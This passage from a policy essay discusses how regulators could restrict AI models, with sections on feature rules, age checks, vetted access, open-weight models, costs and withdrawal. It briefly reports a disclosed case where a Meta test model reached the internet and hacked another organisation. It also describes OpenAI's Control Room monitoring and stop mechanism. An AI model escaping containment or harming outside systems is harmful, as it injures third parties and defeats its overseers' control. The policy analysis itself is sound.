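Further training can also change a model after a regulator has examined it. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor, K3.1 Pro, in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training and reports particularly large improvements in work involving repeated coding, tool use and debugging. An order that named K3 in August would not have covered the more capable version in October. Mills counted hundreds of smaller variants on top of the new frontier models released during his review, so a list of model names would soon be out of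 date.

A rule could instead name an application, a feature or a use.

| Target | Example | Main advantage | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K3 | Easy to identify | Release a slightly different version |
| Application | Companion chatbots | Covers every model that a company might build one on | Sell the chatbot as a general assistant |
| Feature | Unprompted messages to minors | Easy to observe, and the rest of the product stays on sale | Get the same effect by other means |
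| Use | Breaking into computers | Leaves harmless uses alone | Disguise the request or split it into innocent parts |

Features are usually the best target when the harm comes from how a company built its product. But the rule has to define the feature by its effect, because a company can often produce the same effect in several ways. Suppose a rule banned chatbots from keeping a file of facts about users under 18. A developer could delete the file and have the model reread all the user's old conversations before each reply. A better rule would say that nothing a minor tells the chatbot in one conversation may affect its replies in a later one.

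That wording would also stop a maths tutor from remembering that a pupil struggles with fractions. The regulator could exempt records of schoolwork, but developers could then try to make other products fit the exemption. The regulator would probably have to revise the rule as it saw how companies responded.

Inspectors could check compliance without understanding the model. They could open test accounts for invented teenagers, tell the chatbot an unusual fact, such as the name of a pet lizard, and later start a new conversation to see whether the fact came up. If it never did in 300 independent tests, they could be 95% confident that the chatbot would reveal such a fact in fewer than 1% of similar conversations. A stored fact could still shape replies in subtler ways, so inspectors would also need to examine the code and the company's records. A dishonest company might also recognise the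 test accounts.

Uses are harder to police. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether the person wants to repair it or attack it. For abilities like this, a regulator may be more effective if it checks who the user is.

### Limits by type of user

Financial regulators protect retail clients and leave professional clients mostly unrestricted. Age limits apply the same idea to AI, and they make sense for a companion chatbot because the person they protect is the user.

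They depend on age checks, which make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are under 18. A check recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

0.90 × 100,000 = 90,000 minors flagged

0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000 adults flagged

A third of the people flagged are adults, who must show identification or lose the feature, while 10,000 minors get through. A restriction that reaches nine in ten minors can still prevent most of the harm, unless those who evade it are the ones most attached to the chatbot. A regulator should therefore find out which minors get through, as well as how many.

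Developers already limit some powerful models to users they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first.

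An experienced trader may be exempt from a leverage cap because the losses fall mainly on the trader. But an experienced hacker can do more damage to other people than a beginner can, so skill alone is no reason to grant access to a hacking tool. The developer has to judge whether an applicant is trustworthy and can keep the tool away from thieves and careless employees.

Even a trustworthy user can cause harm by accident. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of US Representative Lieu, describes a case that Meta disclosed in August 2026. An outside testing company misconfigured a test, and a model Meta was developing reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. A rule limiting the model to professional testers would not have prevented the attack. Vetted access therefore needs conditions on how people use the model,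 such as a requirement to test it in a closed environment.

Vetting can also exclude people who would have used the model well. According to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, security researchers said in August that OpenAI had revoked their limited access under its programme for vetted users. A company can choose its customers, but if the law made vetting compulsory, a rejected researcher should get reasons and a quick appeal. Otherwise defenders might still be waiting for permission after attackers had found other tools.

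### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider owns or rents, so the provider can switch it off. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two models.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a faster way to stop the company's own research jobs, using a system that tracks work such as training, testing and data processing and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. ifeng described the steps in November. A monitoring system checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. If a job has to stop, its identification number goes to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not.

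The stop should take at most 35 seconds. The delay arises because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software blocks all requests that depend on it.

Control Room covers OpenAI's internal research, not ChatGPT. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own way to withdraw models. OpenAI also decides when Control Room acts, and no regulator has access to it. Still, it shows that a developer can build a reliable way to stop a large and varied set of jobs, so a regulator could reasonably ask for something similar in products.

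The 35 seconds also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which could easily take days. Stopping the model's output doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If the agent has sent an email or started a program on another computer, somebody has to deal with that separately. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a law would have to cover these after-effects as well as the stop itself.

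A provider can disable a feature such as memory or unprompted messages for one country or age group. An ability such as hacking is harder to switch off selectively because it does not sit in a separate part of the model. The provider can block requests that look dangerous or retrain the model to refuse them, but neither method is certain to work.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and these models are close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) attributes a similar estimate for Chinese models to Mozilla.

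The difference in ability can still be large, because closed models improve a lot in three months. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. General scores are also a poor measure of any one dangerous ability. But K3.1 Pro is good at software security, according to Franzen, so a regulator could not assume that open-weight models are further behind in the area that worries it most than they are in general.

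Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' models are getting cheaper as well as better. This is a good point about commercial competition. The trend also helps a regulator, since ordinary users who stay with hosted services stay within reach of the rules. But it doesn't address the risk from someone who wants a model with no safeguards and would accept one that was a few months old.

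The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, about 47 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Most people would therefore use such a model through a company that hosts it, and a regulator can give orders to that company. Some of these companies are large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text models read and write) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI was handling for outside developers at the end of March.

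A regulator could require hosting companies to check users' ages for certain products, watch for attacks, or stop offering a particular model. These duties would not bind a company that bought enough hardware to run its own copy. They would also become less effective over time, because smaller models catch up. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

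Together, these estimates suggest how a regulator's options might shrink after a closed model first reaches some level of ability.

| Time since the closed model | Who can offer the ability | Whom a regulator can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| At first | One or a few developers | Those developers |
| After three to six months | Anyone with enough hardware to run a large open-weight model | Hosting companies and makers of applications |
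| After about a year | Many people with a good home computer | Makers of applications, but few private users |

Companies that sell applications appear in the last row because they need customers. A companion app for teenagers has to advertise, so regulators can find its maker whether it uses ChatGPT's model or a free one. Open-weight models therefore do little to undermine a rule on unprompted messages. But restricting an ability after a model is published will mostly fail if one person can use that ability in secret to hurt strangers.

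### What a 12-month restriction would achieve

The falling cost of AI weakens restrictions on a single provider too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), bases this on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the trend continues,

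cost after *t* years = cost today ÷ 13^*t*

A task that costs £100 today would cost about £28 in six months and £7.70 in a year. The price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

| Annual fall in cost | Cost of the £100 task after a 12-month restriction |
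|---|---|
| 75-fold (new level of performance) | £1.33 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye's average) | £7.70 |
| 5-fold to 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | £10 to £20 |
| 4.7-fold (two years on) | £21.30 |

These figures measure the cost of answering test questions. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the model's part of the work would be nearly 80% cheaper by the time the restriction ended.

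Suppose a regulator suspends one company's model for 12 months because of an ability that no other model has. If an open-weight model matches it after 93 days, the suspension keeps the ability off the market for about a quarter of its term. With a lag of 177 days, it does so for just under half. The lag starts when the closed model first gains the ability, so a regulator that took two months to act would gain about one month in the first case. A closed competitor might catch up sooner. For the rest of the suspension, the restricted company would lose customers while the public faced much the same danger from other models.

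A short delay can still be valuable if people use it. In an invented example, suppose vetted defenders with access to a hacking model can repair 10% of the remaining flaws in important software each week. After 13 weeks, which is roughly Kimi's lag, the share still unrepaired would be

0.9¹³ = about 25%

Three-quarters of the flaws would be gone by the time attackers had an open-weight model that could exploit them. If the regulator suspended the model for everyone, including defenders, it would lose most of that benefit. For this kind of danger, a few months of vetted access would do more good than a year's ban on one provider.

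Falling costs matter less for a feature such as unprompted messages, which any competent programmer can already build. Keeping the feature away from teenagers depends on a rule that applies to every seller, and falling costs would mainly increase the number of sellers to supervise. If running a popular companion app costs £130,000 a month now, a 13-fold fall would cut that to £10,000, which many more small developers could afford.

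### Providers abroad

A rule for every seller has to cover foreign ones, and some of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported in July that analysts expected Beijing-based Moonshot to narrow the gap with American companies within weeks. A national regulator can write rules that cover foreign sellers, but it may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no office or property in the country. Some customers will also buy a restricted product from sellers abroad, as CFD clients have shown.

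The regulator can put pressure on such a company through businesses that do have a local presence. An app store could remove its app for customers in that country. Users could still open the service in a web browser or hide their location, but many teenagers would not bother. Payment firms could refuse to process subscriptions, which would hurt a companion app that relied on monthly fees but have little effect on one that made its money from advertising or took payment in cryptocurrency. Cloud companies could stop renting computers to the company, but it could keep running the service if it had its own or rented them in another country.

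These businesses have blunt tools. An app store, for example, can remove an app but cannot switch off its memory for users under 18, so a modest restriction on one feature could become a ban on the whole product. The regulator would do better to threaten removal. A foreign company with many paying customers in the country has good reason to change one feature if it would otherwise lose them all. A company with few customers there may ignore the threat, but it can also do less harm there.

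The regulator should name the app and the feature it objects to. If it told app stores to remove every "unsafe" chatbot, the stores would have to decide which ones were unsafe, and would probably remove too many out of caution. Foreign developers should also be able to appeal, since a store has little reason to defend a small company's app.

### People and businesses that depend on a model

Successfully enforcing a restriction can itself cause harm. Replika's users showed how upsetting a change to a companion chatbot can be, and developers also withdraw models for commercial reasons. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and 99.9% of use had already moved to a newer model by January. But on a service with 100 million users, the remaining 0.1% would be 100,000 people, and those who stay with an old model longest are probably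 the most attached to it.

Removing a model from ChatGPT does not automatically remove it from the separate service that developers use to build their own products. OpenAI planned to end developers' access to one version of GPT-4o three days after removing the model from ChatGPT. A restriction that covered only the chatbot could therefore leave the same model available in other companies' apps. Extending the restriction to the developer service could break software for users who had never heard of GPT-4o.

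Businesses may find it hard to switch away from a restricted model. The law firm CMS's summary, *The Mills Review*, notes the review's concern that finance relies on a small number of model providers and large cloud companies. Mills warns that the effects of a change or failure in a widely used model could spread rapidly through firms and markets. An order to withdraw the model could have the same effect. He found that one in five British adults are already open to AI making decisions for them. If many of them let agents pay their bills, those bills could go unpaid when a model is suddenly withdrawn.

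Notice would reduce this damage but leave the risky product in use for longer. Suppose an immediate withdrawal would cost businesses £5 million in disruption, and 30 days' notice would cut that to £1 million. If the product does £2 million of harm a month, the total costs are:

immediate withdrawal: £5 million

withdrawal with notice: £1 million + £2 million = £3 million

Giving notice is the better choice here as long as the harm stays below £4 million a month. If a product might cause a disaster within the month, stopping it at once would be justified.

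The regulator could also stop new sign-ups immediately and give existing customers more time, much as ASIC's orders don't affect products that people already hold. For a companion chatbot, it could let users keep a copy of their conversations and require the company to explain the change in advance. For a model that businesses rely on, it could require the provider to offer a safer substitute, and require banks and other essential services to test a replacement in advance. The review recommends a coordinated plan for responding to AI incidents that affect the whole financial system, and that plan could cover cases where a regulator switches off a model. Falling costs help, since a business that loses its model will often find another of similar quality at a lower price within a few months.
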